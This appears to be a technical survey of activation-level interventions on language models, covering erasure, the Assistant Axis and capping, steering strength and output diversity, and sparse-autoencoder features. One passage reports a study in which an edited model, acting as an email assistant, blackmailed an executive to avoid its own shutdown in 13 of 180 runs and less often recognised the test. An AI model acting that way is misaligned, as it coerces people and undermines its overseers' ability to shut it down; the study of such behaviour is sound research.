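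Maczan didn't measure diversity, so it is harder to say whether the output narrowed. The disclaimer rates allow a crude check. In Llama, the share of responses with a disclaimer fell from almost half to a quarter, which makes the output more uniform by this measure. In Gemma it fell from 75% to 65%, which makes the output less uniform. The missing disclaimers could have been replaced by many different answers or by one stock paragraph about neural networks, and the two scores don't show which.

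The template itself narrows output. *The Price of Format* (2025) reports that chat templates lower next-token entropy over the first 50 steps of a response, and that prompts without such structure produce the responses that vary most in meaning. Adding the disclaimer direction to prompts without a template restored disclaimers to at least the level the template produces. Nobody seems to have checked whether adding the direction also lowers entropy.

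### Suppressing words the model is ready to use

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tried a broader deletion in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They looked for the parts of a hidden state that dispose a model to use a given word, now or later. A small change Δ to the state at some layer changes the final hidden state by roughly JΔ, where J is a matrix of derivatives. They averaged J over a thousand prompts and over the current and all later tokens. The logit of token i changes by about wᵢ·JΔ, so each token in the vocabulary has its own direction, Jᵀwᵢ.

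These directions can be active for words that never appear in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the direction for "spider" is active in its middle layers. Replacing it with the direction for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variance in the hidden states.

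For the main deletion experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active directions at each token and layer and zeroed the state's projection onto each of them. They spared any token among the unedited model's ten likeliest next tokens, so that they wouldn't simply delete the answer. LEACE deletes the same subspace everywhere, whereas this edit deletes whatever happens to be active. They applied it over narrower or wider bands of layers, and the widest band separated two groups of tasks:

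- Scores stayed close to normal on sentiment classification, judging grammar, multiple-choice questions and extracting answers from a passage.
- Scores fell well below those of Claude Haiku 4.5, an unedited smaller model, on two-step reasoning, translation, summaries, trivia without answer options and writing sonnets.

Deletion reduced performance on mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written working replaces the deleted intermediate results.

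On ordinary documents, the deletion did not change most next-token predictions. In the paper's examples of predictions that did change, the text stayed fluent but reflected "a generic prior" instead of something inferred from the passage, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name. If many passages get the same generic continuation, the output has become less sensitive to the prompt, much as it did in the toy model. This is the best evidence in these studies that deletion narrows output, but the examples were selected, and nobody compared the output across prompts.

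The same kind of deletion, over an earlier band of layers, changed how the larger Claude models write about experience. When asked to narrate their stream of consciousness, these models normally use sensory and emotional language. After the deletion they wrote fluently but in a flat, mechanical style, while control edits of the same size left the language close to normal. Descriptions of other people changed too, and an account of someone opening a long-awaited letter read more like an event log. Graded story quality fell only slightly. The deletion did replace one style with a plainer one, but a plain style can still cover a wide range of content.

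Deleting a concept can also widen a model's range of behaviour. In one test, the model had to name a country other than the one a sentence implied. Deleting the implied country's direction in early middle layers made the model name that country about five times as often, apparently because the model uses that direction to avoid the word. In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to prevent its own shutdown. The unedited model attempted this in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues deleted directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13, and it stated far less often that the scenario was a test.

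### The missing diversity measurements

No erasure study of a language model seems to measure the diversity of its output directly, though one may exist. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), for example, scores edited models on questions about the erased concept, on fluency and instruction-following, and on how easily further training restores the knowledge. The edited models did much worse on open questions about the concept than on multiple-choice ones. This resembles the split between writing and recognition in Anthropic's experiment, although guessing alone would get 25% of the four-option questions right.

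A direct test would compare how much responses to the same prompt vary, and how much responses change with the prompt, with and without the erasure. It would need many responses to each of many prompts, and a control that erases a random subspace of the same size.

*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) has the nearest existing measurement, which concerns steering. It studies simulations in which interacting models' output becomes less varied in meaning. Steering against sycophancy, the tendency to agree too readily, didn't reliably restore the lost variety, though each condition had only three runs. Training the models to be more diverse made the runs differ more from each other, but largely because each run kept repeating its own nonsense tokens.

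## Holding a model's persona within a range

Bounding a component of the hidden state alters the model less than deleting it, because states within the limit stay as they are. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a bound to keep chat models in their assistant character. Developers train these models to answer as a helpful AI assistant, but they can also play a pirate or a ghost, and they sometimes leave the assistant character when nobody wants them to.

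Holding a model's persona within a range is meant to narrow the model's behaviour. This might remove only harmful characters, or it might also remove harmless characters and styles of writing.

### From 275 roles to a persona space

Lu and colleagues used the open models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from editor and gamer to oracle and hive, and wrote five system prompts (standing instructions that precede the conversation) for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, producing 1,200 responses per role.

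Another language model judged whether each response was fully in character, partly in character (the role-playing model still described itself as an AI) or out of character. Lu and colleagues discarded the out-of-character responses. For each role, they averaged the hidden states at a middle layer separately for the fully and partly in-character responses, producing up to two role vectors. They kept only vectors based on at least ten responses, which left 377 to 463 per model.

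Principal component analysis finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. The first 4 of these directions, called components, cover 70% of the variance among role vectors in Gemma, compared with 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Lu and colleagues call the resulting space persona space. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes the evidence for it as "promising but still limited", because it comes from one study of 275 roles in fairly small models.

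The role vectors are averages over the same questions, which removes much of the variation due to content. Ordinary chats vary in many other ways, and across 18,777 responses from a public collection of conversations, the components of persona space explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in hidden states, depending on the model. Lu and colleagues suggest that most of the rest reflects content and syntax. A small share of variance can still matter a great deal, as it did when Anthropic's researchers deleted word directions from Claude.

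### The Assistant Axis

In all three models, the top component of persona space had characters such as bards, ghosts and bohemians at one end and evaluators, analysts and consultants at the other. When the models answered the questions as themselves, their average state was almost at the consultants' end of this component, but somewhere in the middle of the other leading components.

Lu and colleagues therefore used a simpler way to compute the direction. At each layer, they subtracted the average of the fully in-character role vectors from the average default state. They call the result the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with the top component was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. They recommend the subtraction because the top component may represent something else in another model, as it did in Llama 3.1 70B.

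Adding the axis with a negative strength pushes a model away from the Assistant. With a moderate push, the models were more likely to take on a role completely, inventing names, birthplaces and years of experience. With a stronger push, Llama and Gemma both shifted to a mystical, theatrical voice. Anthropic notes in its summary of the work that this prose can appear "regardless of the prompt". In the paper's examples, Llama answers as a researcher, a planner, a moderator and an engineer, and all four answers mention a tapestry. These examples were selected, but they suggest that the model becomes less sensitive to the prompt at the end of the axis opposite the Assistant.

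### Persona drift

Models also move along the axis without steering, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. In each of four areas, they had a language model play the user in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns. The models mostly stayed near the Assistant end in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy or in which the user pressed them about their own nature.

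A reply's position depended mainly on the latest user message. An embedding of that message predicted 53–77% of the variance in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. Requests for bounded tasks and technical explanations kept models near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures and requests to write in a particular authorial voice moved them away. Such voice requests are probably why Gemma drifted somewhat in writing conversations.

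The persona stability seen in coding conversations may not hold in longer work. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in long coding-agent sessions and found substantial drift in some. Inserting one exchange of about 78 tokens brought all 23 closer to their usual assistant style without editing hidden states.

### The capping rule

Activation capping keeps the component along the axis from falling below a limit τ. At each chosen layer, and for every token, the hidden state h changes as follows:

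h ← h − v·min(⟨h,v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and ⟨h,v⟩ is the component of h along it. Suppose τ is 1. If the component is −2, the minimum is −3, so the rule adds 3v and raises the component to 1. If the component is 4, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change.

A component of −5 would also rise to 1. Capping a state below the limit has the same effect as deleting its component along v and then adding τv, so it loses the same information as deletion.

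Lu and colleagues call this operation a cap, although the formula sets a minimum. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) calls the same operation a floor. That paper applies bounds to a model's written reasoning to stop the model from exploiting flaws in how its work is scored.

The toy model with three tokens shows how a minimum can narrow output. One prompt puts the state at (1,0) and another puts it at (−1,0). A minimum of 1 on the first coordinate leaves the first state unchanged and moves the second to (1,0), so both prompts give the same distribution. For the second prompt, the probability of token A rises from 6% to 79%, and the entropy falls from 0.89 to 0.67 nats. Real states also differ in thousands of other directions, so setting a minimum on one component removes only part of the difference between them.

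### Choosing the limit and the layers

To set τ, Lu and colleagues computed projections onto the axis for 912,000 responses per model. These included the default and role responses, and responses to prompts that encouraged or discouraged 240 character traits. They tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, and the 25th gave the best trade-off between preventing harm and preserving ability. That limit was also close to the average projection of the Assistant's responses.

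It isn't clear how many responses this limit would affect. Read literally, a minimum at the 25th percentile changes the lowest quarter of the projections. But the average Assistant response would then be oddly low on an axis that is supposed to have the Assistant at the top. The paper's appendix also describes a limit at the 1st percentile as stricter than one at the 25th, although a minimum at the 1st would be looser. Both details make sense if Lu and colleagues counted percentiles down from the Assistant end. In that case, the limit would move about three quarters of the calibration responses, most of which come from a model playing a role or showing a trait on request, so it would constrain characters much more broadly than the literal reading implies.

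Capping helped only when Lu and colleagues applied it at several layers at once, probably because later layers can undo an edit made at just one. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at various depths. The best blocks were layers 46 to 53 of Qwen's 64 and layers 56 to 71 of Llama's 80. They did not report capping results for Gemma.

### Fewer harmful answers, similar test scores

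With these settings, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on a set of 1,100 prompts designed to produce them, though Anthropic's summary puts the reduction at roughly 50%. Unedited models gave harmful answers to such prompts between 65% and 89% of the time, so a 60% reduction would leave a rate of roughly 26% to 35%.

Scores barely changed on four tests of ability:

- IFEval: 541 problems that check whether a model follows explicit instructions
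- MMLU Pro: 1,400 multiple-choice questions across many subjects
- GSM8k: 1,000 school mathematics problems
- EQ-Bench: 171 questions about emotions

Some settings slightly improved scores. Lu and colleagues picked the best setting by its results on these same tests, so the reported trade-off probably looks a little better than it is. They then checked that setting on a few longer conversations, where it also worked.

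The paper does not measure output diversity or test creative writing. Most questions in its four ability tests have one right answer, so a model that gave the same correct answer on every attempt would get full marks on them. IFEval accepts many different texts, but it checks only whether they follow the instructions. In Anthropic's deletion experiment, the quality of Claude's sonnets fell far more than its multiple-choice scores did, so a good score on tests like these is weak evidence that a model can still write in many ways.

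### What the axis does to a base model

The closest evidence on range comes from another experiment in the same paper. Lu and colleagues took the axis from chat models and added it to the hidden states of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, which were trained only to continue text and not to act as assistants. They gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and generated 400 completions for each opening at each steering strength. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then sorted the completions into categories.

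| Subject of completion | Model | Became commoner | Became rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Both | Supportive and professional work, such as therapy or consulting | Religious or spiritual purposes |
| Traits | Gemma | Agreeable traits, such as kind or helpful | Extraverted traits, such as outgoing; neurotic traits, such as anxious |
| Traits | Llama | Agreeable traits, such as kind or helpful | Openness, such as creative or curious |

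Steering along the axis clearly changes which kinds of speaker a base model produces. Whether it reduces their variety depends on how common each kind was beforehand. Suppose that 50% of completions describe religious purposes, 30% supportive work and 20% professional work. If steering changes these shares to 20%, 45% and 35%, the entropy over categories rises slightly, from 1.03 to 1.05 nats. If stronger steering changes them to 5%, 55% and 40%, it falls to 0.85. Lu and colleagues report shifts in categories but no overall measure of variety, and broad categories would hide any loss of variety within them.

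This experiment also used addition, which changes every state, whereas capping would leave some unchanged. Llama's drop in openness is the result most relevant to the concern about creative writing, but a model that describes itself as creative less often may still write as creatively as before.

### Harmless characters far from the Assistant

The best evidence that capping is selective comes from several conversations that Lu and colleagues replayed with the same user messages and the cap in place. In one, Qwen still took on the role the user had assigned but refused harmful requests or offered ethical alternatives. In others, the capped models still gave emotional support to a distressed user, while suggesting contact with other people instead of encouraging isolation. Capping didn't reduce the models to stock refusals, at least in the handful of cases the paper describes.

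A model's position on the axis is also related to how often it gives harmful answers. Lu and colleagues had Qwen answer a harmless question in each of the 275 roles, then asked it a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the Assistant end, the more often the second answer was harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. When the first answer was near the Assistant end, the second was very rarely harmful.

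A correlation of that size leaves many exceptions. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave harmful answers more often. The capping rule depends only on the component along the axis, so it raises two characters with the same component by the same amount. A cap strict enough to restrain the demon would also move the angel towards the Assistant. Poets, bards and actors are at the far end too, and the traits that point away from the Assistant include not only "subversive" but also "dramatic" and "enigmatic", which are useful in fiction.

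Separate evidence links assistant-like states to a plainer voice. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few learned directions. One direction was most active at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. GPT-5 described the answers as "creative, abstract, and whimsical" when researchers weakened this direction, and as "clear, neutral, practical advice" when they strengthened it. The experiment used a different model and a different direction, and the researchers added the direction rather than setting a bound. A cap also acts only on hidden states below its limit, so it wouldn't push an already neutral answer further. But if a story's hidden states fall below the limit, the cap pushes them in a direction that may well make the prose plainer.

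A fair test of role-play needs a baseline, because an unedited model's own dispositions already affect what its characters do. *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role-play in simulated story worlds, provides one by comparing a character's action with what the same model does at the same point in the story without the character description. Adherence is the share of actions that fit the description. Efficacy counts an action only if it fits *and* the model acts differently without the description. If a capped model played every character as a polite consultant, its adherence could stay high for mild characters while its efficacy fell. To measure the cap's effect on voice, one could compare stories written with and without it, using the Vendi Score and a separate quality rating.

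### An English limit in other languages

The claim that capping affects only unusual behaviour also depends on where normal behaviour lies in activation space. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen 3 32B separately in 31 languages. Cosine similarity with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Two separate English extractions had a similarity of 0.969, so sampling noise explains little of the difference.

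They then projected the model's average default state in each language onto the English axis, at the eight layers that Lu and colleagues had capped in Qwen. Only the English default state was above the English limit. The other 30 languages were below it, and those with less text on the web tended to be further below. An English cap would therefore change the model's ordinary answers in all 30 languages, even when nobody had asked it to play a character. It would also raise these average states to the same value along the axis, removing any differences between them in that direction.

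The direction seems to transfer across languages better than the limit does. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant in nine languages, each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful help only 2.1 percentage points more than the English axis did. They suggest calibrating the limit separately for each language. They didn't test the cap, so its effect on the text in those languages remains unmeasured.

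## Adding a steering vector at rising strength

Adding a steering vector moves every hidden state it reaches, by an amount the researcher controls with the steering strength λ, whereas activation capping changes only the states that exceed a limit. Steering is one of the few latent constraints whose effect on diversity researchers have measured directly. In one 2026 study, diversity mostly fell as the strength rose, but in another from the same year, steering generally made the output more diverse.

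### Making the vector

The usual steering vector is the difference between the average hidden states, at one layer, of texts that show a concept and texts that show its opposite. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, in *Activation Addition* (2023), used a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and later researchers averaged over many pairs, a method called contrastive activation addition (CAA). With N pairs of states h⁺ and h⁻, the vector is

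v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Suppose a state has two coordinates. Three polite texts have the states (3,1), (1,2) and (2,0), and three rude ones have (0,1), (1,2) and (−1,0). The averages are (2,1) and (0,1), so their difference, v, is (2,0). The second coordinate varies within both groups but has the same average in each, so it cancels. Steering a new state (0,3) with λ = 0.5 moves it to (1,3).

The cancellation fails if the groups also differ in some other way. If the second coordinate tracks length and the polite texts are longer, averaging 2 instead of 1, v becomes (2,1). Steering towards politeness would then also push the model towards longer text.

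With CAA, λ = 1 moves a state by the full difference between the two averages. Some researchers first rescale v to length 1, and then λ = 1 may move the state much less. Others take the direction from a trained classifier or a sparse autoencoder feature. During generation, the model adds λv again at each new token.

### Why a strong push concentrates probability

The effect of λ is easiest to calculate when the researcher adds the vector to the final hidden state. The logit of token i then changes from zᵢ to zᵢ + λgᵢ, where gᵢ = wᵢ·v is the token's gain. Differentiating the softmax gives

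dpᵢ/dλ = pᵢ(gᵢ − ḡ)

Here ḡ is the average gain over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. A token becomes more likely as long as its gain is above this average. But the average rises with λ, because probability keeps moving towards tokens with high gains. Most tokens that become more likely at first therefore become less likely once the average exceeds their gain, and only the tokens with the highest gain keep becoming more likely.

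Suppose a model is completing "The food was", and a vector for enthusiasm gives "bad", "fine", "good" and "superb" gains of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| λ | bad | fine | good | superb | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 25% | 14% | 1% | 0.97 |
| 1 | 24% | 27% | 41% | 8% | 1.26 |
| 2 | 4% | 13% | 54% | 29% | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 0.7% | 20% | 79% | 0.55 |
| 8 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.03 |

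As in the toy model, steering weakly away from the most likely word spreads the distribution out, while steering strongly concentrates it on a single word.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that this rise and fall happens in a simplified model that has perfectly learned a small artificial language, in which each concept is its own set of tokens. The probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those of tokens inside it, so there can be a range of strengths where the concept is prominent before the distribution collapses onto a few tokens. The peaks also move with the context, so no single strength is best for every prompt. They tested their predictions on eleven language models and found the same pattern.

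Very strong steering should also make the output depend less on the prompt, as it did in the toy model. A transformer rescales the hidden state before each layer uses it. If λv is much larger than the rest of the state, the rescaled state points almost entirely along v, and the next-token probabilities approach the same distribution for every prompt.

### Diversity at ten strengths

Deshpande and colleagues steered two open models, OLMo 2 7B and 32B, towards four faults:

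- unfaithfulness, meaning claims that a supplied document doesn't support
- toxicity
- hallucination
- sycophancy

They made a vector for each fault in four ways: CAA, CAA with the vector rescaled to length 1, logistic regression (a linear classifier), and recursive feature machines, which repeatedly fit a nonlinear classifier and find the direction its predictions are most sensitive to.

The researchers added each vector at every layer, at ten strengths from 0.1 to 1.0, and generated 256-token responses to 100 prompts per fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how strongly each response showed the fault, and a reward model scored its coherence. They measured diversity within each response using MTLD, and across each set of 100 responses using the compression ratio.

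As the strength rose, the faults grew stronger and coherence fell. Set-level diversity fell in seven of the eight combinations of model and fault, with correlations as low as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the 7B model, where the correlation was +0.73. Sample-level diversity correlated more weakly with strength, with correlations close to zero for unfaithfulness and toxicity. Deshpande and colleagues conclude that steering reduces variety across responses more than within them.

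These correlations can't support that comparison. A correlation of −0.93 means that diversity fell steadily, and a fall of 1% can produce it as easily as a fall of 50%. The sample-level correlations also use 1,000 individual responses, which vary a lot for reasons unrelated to steering, while the set-level ones use ten points, one for each strength. Each point pools 100 responses, which removes most of that noise.

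Suppose the expected score drops by one point with each increase in steering strength, from 80 to 71, and individual responses at each strength have a standard deviation of 25. The correlation between strength and score would be about −0.11 over 1,000 individual responses, but about −0.75 over the ten averages.

For the recursive feature machine's hallucination vector in the 32B model, steering strength correlated at −0.92 with set-level diversity but at only 0.07 with the hallucination rating. Either the vector made responses more alike without making them much more hallucinatory, or both effects were small and only the pooled diversity measure showed a clear change.

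Length is another problem, since longer texts tend to score as less diverse. The 32B model's responses got longer as the strength rose, which would exaggerate any loss of diversity. The 7B model's responses mostly got shorter, which would hide a loss, so the declines in that model are better evidence. In the one combination where diversity rose, responses became less coherent with all four vectors and shorter with three of them. Both changes can make text look more diverse, so the rise may not be real.

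Deshpande and colleagues generated only one response to each prompt at each setting, so their set-level scores can't show whether a steered model would give a smaller range of answers to a repeated prompt. Suppose an unsteered model has a single fixed answer to each of 100 prompts, all different, and after steering it answers every prompt with a random choice from the same 20 answers. The set shrinks from 100 different answers to about 20 because the answers no longer depend on the prompt, but the entropy for each prompt rises from 0 to 3.0 nats.

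None of the four vectors was a matched random direction either, so the decline could partly result from disturbing the hidden states that much in any direction.

### Steered text as training data

Deshpande and colleagues wanted to use the steered text to train detectors of bad responses. These detectors need many examples of each fault, which well-behaved models rarely produce. For each fault, they took an existing training set, replaced its faulty responses with steered ones from the 7B model, and trained a Mistral 7B model to tell faulty responses from good ones. They then tested it on real, unsteered responses. For comparison, they trained other detectors on the original examples and on faulty responses obtained by prompting.

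The table gives each detector's AUROC, the chance that it scores a random faulty response above a random good one. A detector that guesses would have an AUROC of 0.5.

| Fault | Original examples | Prompted examples | Best steered examples | Steered runs better than prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.991 | 2 of 28 |
| Sycophancy | 0.944 | 0.739 | 0.781 | 8 of 28 |
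| Unfaithfulness | 0.768 | 0.620 | 0.697 | 19 of 28 |
| Toxicity | 0.926 | 0.836 | 0.814 | 0 of 28 |

Steering thus succeeded in 29 of 112 runs. Another 24 runs, which steered only one layer, added 12 successes, for a total of 41 in 136. Those 24 runs all used unfaithfulness, the fault for which steering had worked best, so the total somewhat overstates how often steering works. The "best steered" column also favors steering, because it compares the best of 28 runs with a single prompted run.

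So few settings worked because a useful example has to show the fault in text that is still coherent. If steering is too weak, the response is labelled "faulty" without showing the fault. If it is too strong, the text breaks down or repeats itself, and the detector may learn to recognise broken text instead of the fault. With plain CAA for hallucination, the AUROC was 0.988 at a strength of 0.4 and 0.941 at 0.6, then dropped to 0.653 at 0.7 and stayed near there up to 1.0.

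For all four faults, a higher fault rating was associated with a worse detector, with correlations from −0.41 to −0.79. Deshpande and colleagues wanted a better way to choose a setting without training a detector each time, so they combined the fault rating, coherence and diversity in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever any one component is low. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a harmonic mean of 0.25.

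| Score | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Unfaithfulness | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence alone | +0.81 | −0.69 | +0.60 | +0.88 |
| Fault rating and coherence | +0.29 | +0.38 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| The same, with n-gram diversity | +0.31 | +0.43 | +0.27 | +0.43 |

The numbers are correlations with the detector's AUROC. Adding diversity improved the combined score for every fault and made all four correlations positive, but it helped very little with hallucination and sycophancy. Coherence alone predicted AUROC much better for three of the faults, but its correlation was negative for sycophancy. In the one-layer runs, the combined scores with diversity did better, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.65.

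Like the correlations with strength, the combined score doesn't measure the size of a drop in diversity. Before combining the components, Deshpande and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest value in a series of strengths became 0 and its highest became 1, which makes a trivial drop count as much as a severe one.

### When steering makes output more varied

Cegin and colleagues also used steering to produce training data, but for classifying the sentiment and topic of texts in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Javanese. They steered two Gemma 2 models and two Llama 3.1 models with two kinds of vector. The language vector is the average state for one language minus the average for the other ten. The quality vector is the average state for human-written text minus the average for a degraded copy of it. The researchers made the copy by machine-translating the text into English,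 then Chinese, then English again, and finally back into the original language.

The researchers added a vector at one layer, about 21%, 48% or 74% of the way through the model. Each prompt was a simple request, such as one for a positive review in Slovak. They collected 50 texts per sentiment and 20 per topic, so most of the variety they measured was between answers to the same prompt.

Without examples in the prompt, steering generally raised diversity, measured by both runs of three characters and embedding distance. The gains were largest in the smaller models and at the earliest layer, while Gemma 2 27B changed little. With five examples, the results were mixed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the language vector at the earliest layer raised embedding distance by 57%, while the quality vector at the middle layer lowered it by 45%.

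Some of these gains probably come from worse text. The 57% increase came with a 9% drop in how well the texts matched the requested label and a 6% drop in fluency, as rated by another language model. Those ratings covered only the strengths that gave the best classifiers, while the diversity scores averaged over all strengths, including the high ones at which the Llama models often broke down. Cegin and colleagues also removed duplicate texts, which would hide repeated answers, the clearest sign of mode collapse.

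The training results suggest that much of the text was usable. Quality steering at the earliest layer improved the classifiers in 98% of combinations of model and language when the researchers picked the best strength for each combination, and in 80% when they used one fixed strength for each model.

Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. Steering can make answers to one prompt more varied while making answers to different prompts more alike, as in the example with 20 shared answers. The studies also differed in at least three other ways that could matter:

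- **Layers.** In the OLMo models, the vector entered the residual stream at every layer, so the pushes accumulated. For their one-layer runs, Deshpande and colleagues used strengths of 7 to 19 instead of 0.4 to 1.0. After a single early push, most of the network can still adjust to the change.
- **Goal.** A vector towards sycophancy points to one kind of answer. A vector towards human writing points to a category that is probably more varied than the model's own text.
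- **Starting point.** A model that writes formulaic reviews in Maltese has room to become more varied, like the distribution in the first row of the table of food words. Examples in the prompt may already supply some of that variety, which would explain why steering added less when they were present.

Nobody seems to have varied these factors one at a time. The goal may matter most, since a researcher can even choose vectors that push several runs away from each other, as in *Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-time Stiefel Activation Steering* (2026).

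### Repetition and truncation

Past some strength, the model no longer produces usable text. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* (ICML 2026) examines this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with seven behaviours. It divides the failures into repetition collapse and truncation collapse, and reports that they can set in abruptly. Whether the model collapsed depended on the steering strength, the behaviour, and whether the model was steered towards that behaviour or away from it.

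The formula for gains gives one reason to expect this asymmetry. A large positive λ concentrates probability on the tokens with the highest gain, while a large negative λ concentrates it on those with the lowest. The two groups may contain quite different kinds of token.

In the OLMo results, lower diversity likely reflects the same model failure. With plain CAA for hallucination in the 7B model, steering strength correlated at −0.90 with coherence, −0.77 with MTLD and −0.79 with length. As strength rose, the text became less coherent, more repetitive and shorter, and the detector's AUROC suddenly dropped in these same settings.

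Steering only the early tokens of a response reduced collapse in Llama and kept the intended effect. This is plausible because a model generates each token based on the earlier ones. Once a response begins sycophantically, it tends to continue that way, and further steering may add little except damage. This method may still not preserve diversity, since a steered opening could lead many responses to continue in similar ways.

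### Adapting the strength to each state

Another remedy is to keep steering throughout but limit each push so that the state stays within its usual range. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) first record the hidden states for prompts where the model already shows the target behaviour. They reduce these states to a few principal components and measure how far each state lies from the average, with distance counting for less in directions where the states vary more. The limit is the distance that 95% of the states fall within. At each token, the method uses the largest strength that keeps the steered state inside this limit.

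In one dimension, suppose the target states have an average of 4 and the limit is 2, so the allowed range is 2 to 6. If v is 4, a state at 0 gets a strength of 1.5, a state at 3 gets 0.75, and a state at 7 gets −0.25, so all three end up at 6.

The same thing happens with more dimensions. Two states that differ only along v always end up at the same point, because the adaptive method pushes the one further along v by correspondingly less. Deletion also removes this difference, whereas adding a fixed vector preserves it. The adaptive method also moves states already within the normal range, which a cap would leave unchanged. Keeping states in a familiar region may therefore prevent nonsense while making the model slightly less sensitive to its prompt.

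Vogels and colleagues tested the method on six models with up to 9 billion parameters. Their main score is the share of responses that steering corrects, out of those that lack the target behaviour. In three tests with free-form answers, the adaptive method averaged 0.43 to 0.64, depending on the model, compared with 0.26 to 0.41 for CAA at a fixed strength of 1. On the refusal test alone, fixed CAA scored higher in three of the six models. The adaptive method's perplexity was slightly higher than fixed CAA's in every model, though still low.

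They didn't measure diversity, and perplexity is a poor substitute for it. Text that repeats one phrase is easy to predict and so has low perplexity.

Another adaptive method, MERA, did much worse on the refusal test. It scored 0.01 with Gemma 2 2B, and one answer about prescription drugs broke down into fragments such as "here" and "for the". On average, MERA used more than twice as much steering strength on that test as the method by Vogels and colleagues. On a test of preference for immediate reward, however, it used slightly less strength than their method, and its output stayed fluent.

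MERA's rule is the same operation as activation capping. But Lu and colleagues set their limit using responses that showed the relevant personas, whereas Vogels and colleagues set MERA's limit using a spam-filtering dataset and applied that limit to every other behaviour. A badly placed limit could explain much of the collapse.

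## Turning single features up and down

A researcher who makes a steering vector from the difference between two averages has to choose a concept first and collect texts that show it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE), by contrast, is a second network that learns thousands or millions of directions, called features, from a model's hidden states without labels. Researchers work out what each feature stands for afterwards, by reading the text that activates it.

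Experiments since 2024 suggest that features don't always stand for exactly one concept, so turning a feature down to restrict one concept may also affect the rest of the model's range.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The first half of an SAE, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature i:

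fᵢ(h) = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The maximum keeps activations from going below zero. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of feature directions dᵢ, weighted by their activations:

ĥ = b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all these vectors to make ĥ close to h while keeping the activations small. For directions of length 1, it minimises |h − ĥ|² + β Σᵢ fᵢ, where β sets how strongly activations are penalised.

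Suppose the hidden state has two coordinates and the SAE has three features, with directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8). The state (1.2,1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it also equals 2 times the third. The activations add up to 2.8 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the description with a single active feature.

The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, and fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Their SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the hidden states, so the features may leave up to 35% of it unexplained.

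An SAE has far more features than the layer has dimensions, so the feature directions can't all be at right angles to each other. In the example with three features, adding 5 times the third direction moves the state by (3,4), which also raises its components along the other two. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) uses a similar case, with three independent concepts in two dimensions, to argue that changing one concept inevitably affects others. The overlaps can be tiny in thousands of dimensions, but steering multiplies them. If the cosine between two features is 0.05, a push of 1,000 along one moves the state by 50 along the other.

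### From the Golden Gate Bridge to a usable range

Researchers amplify a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the hidden state, or by clamping the feature, which means adding whatever amount brings its activation to a set value. Many suppress a feature by subtracting a fixed multiple of its direction, but this can push the state past the point where the feature is absent, as with Maczan's disclaimer direction.

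The best-known example is a feature of Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Clamping it to ten times its highest observed activation made the model identify itself as the bridge. For 24 hours in May 2024, Anthropic hosted an online version of the model with the feature turned up. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), this version suggested spending $10 on the bridge's toll and wrote a love story about a car longing to cross the bridge.

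Both answers still did what the user asked, so the output still depended on the prompt. But answers to unrelated prompts now shared a topic, so the set of answers was less diverse in at least that respect. Anthropic gave examples but didn't report a diversity score.

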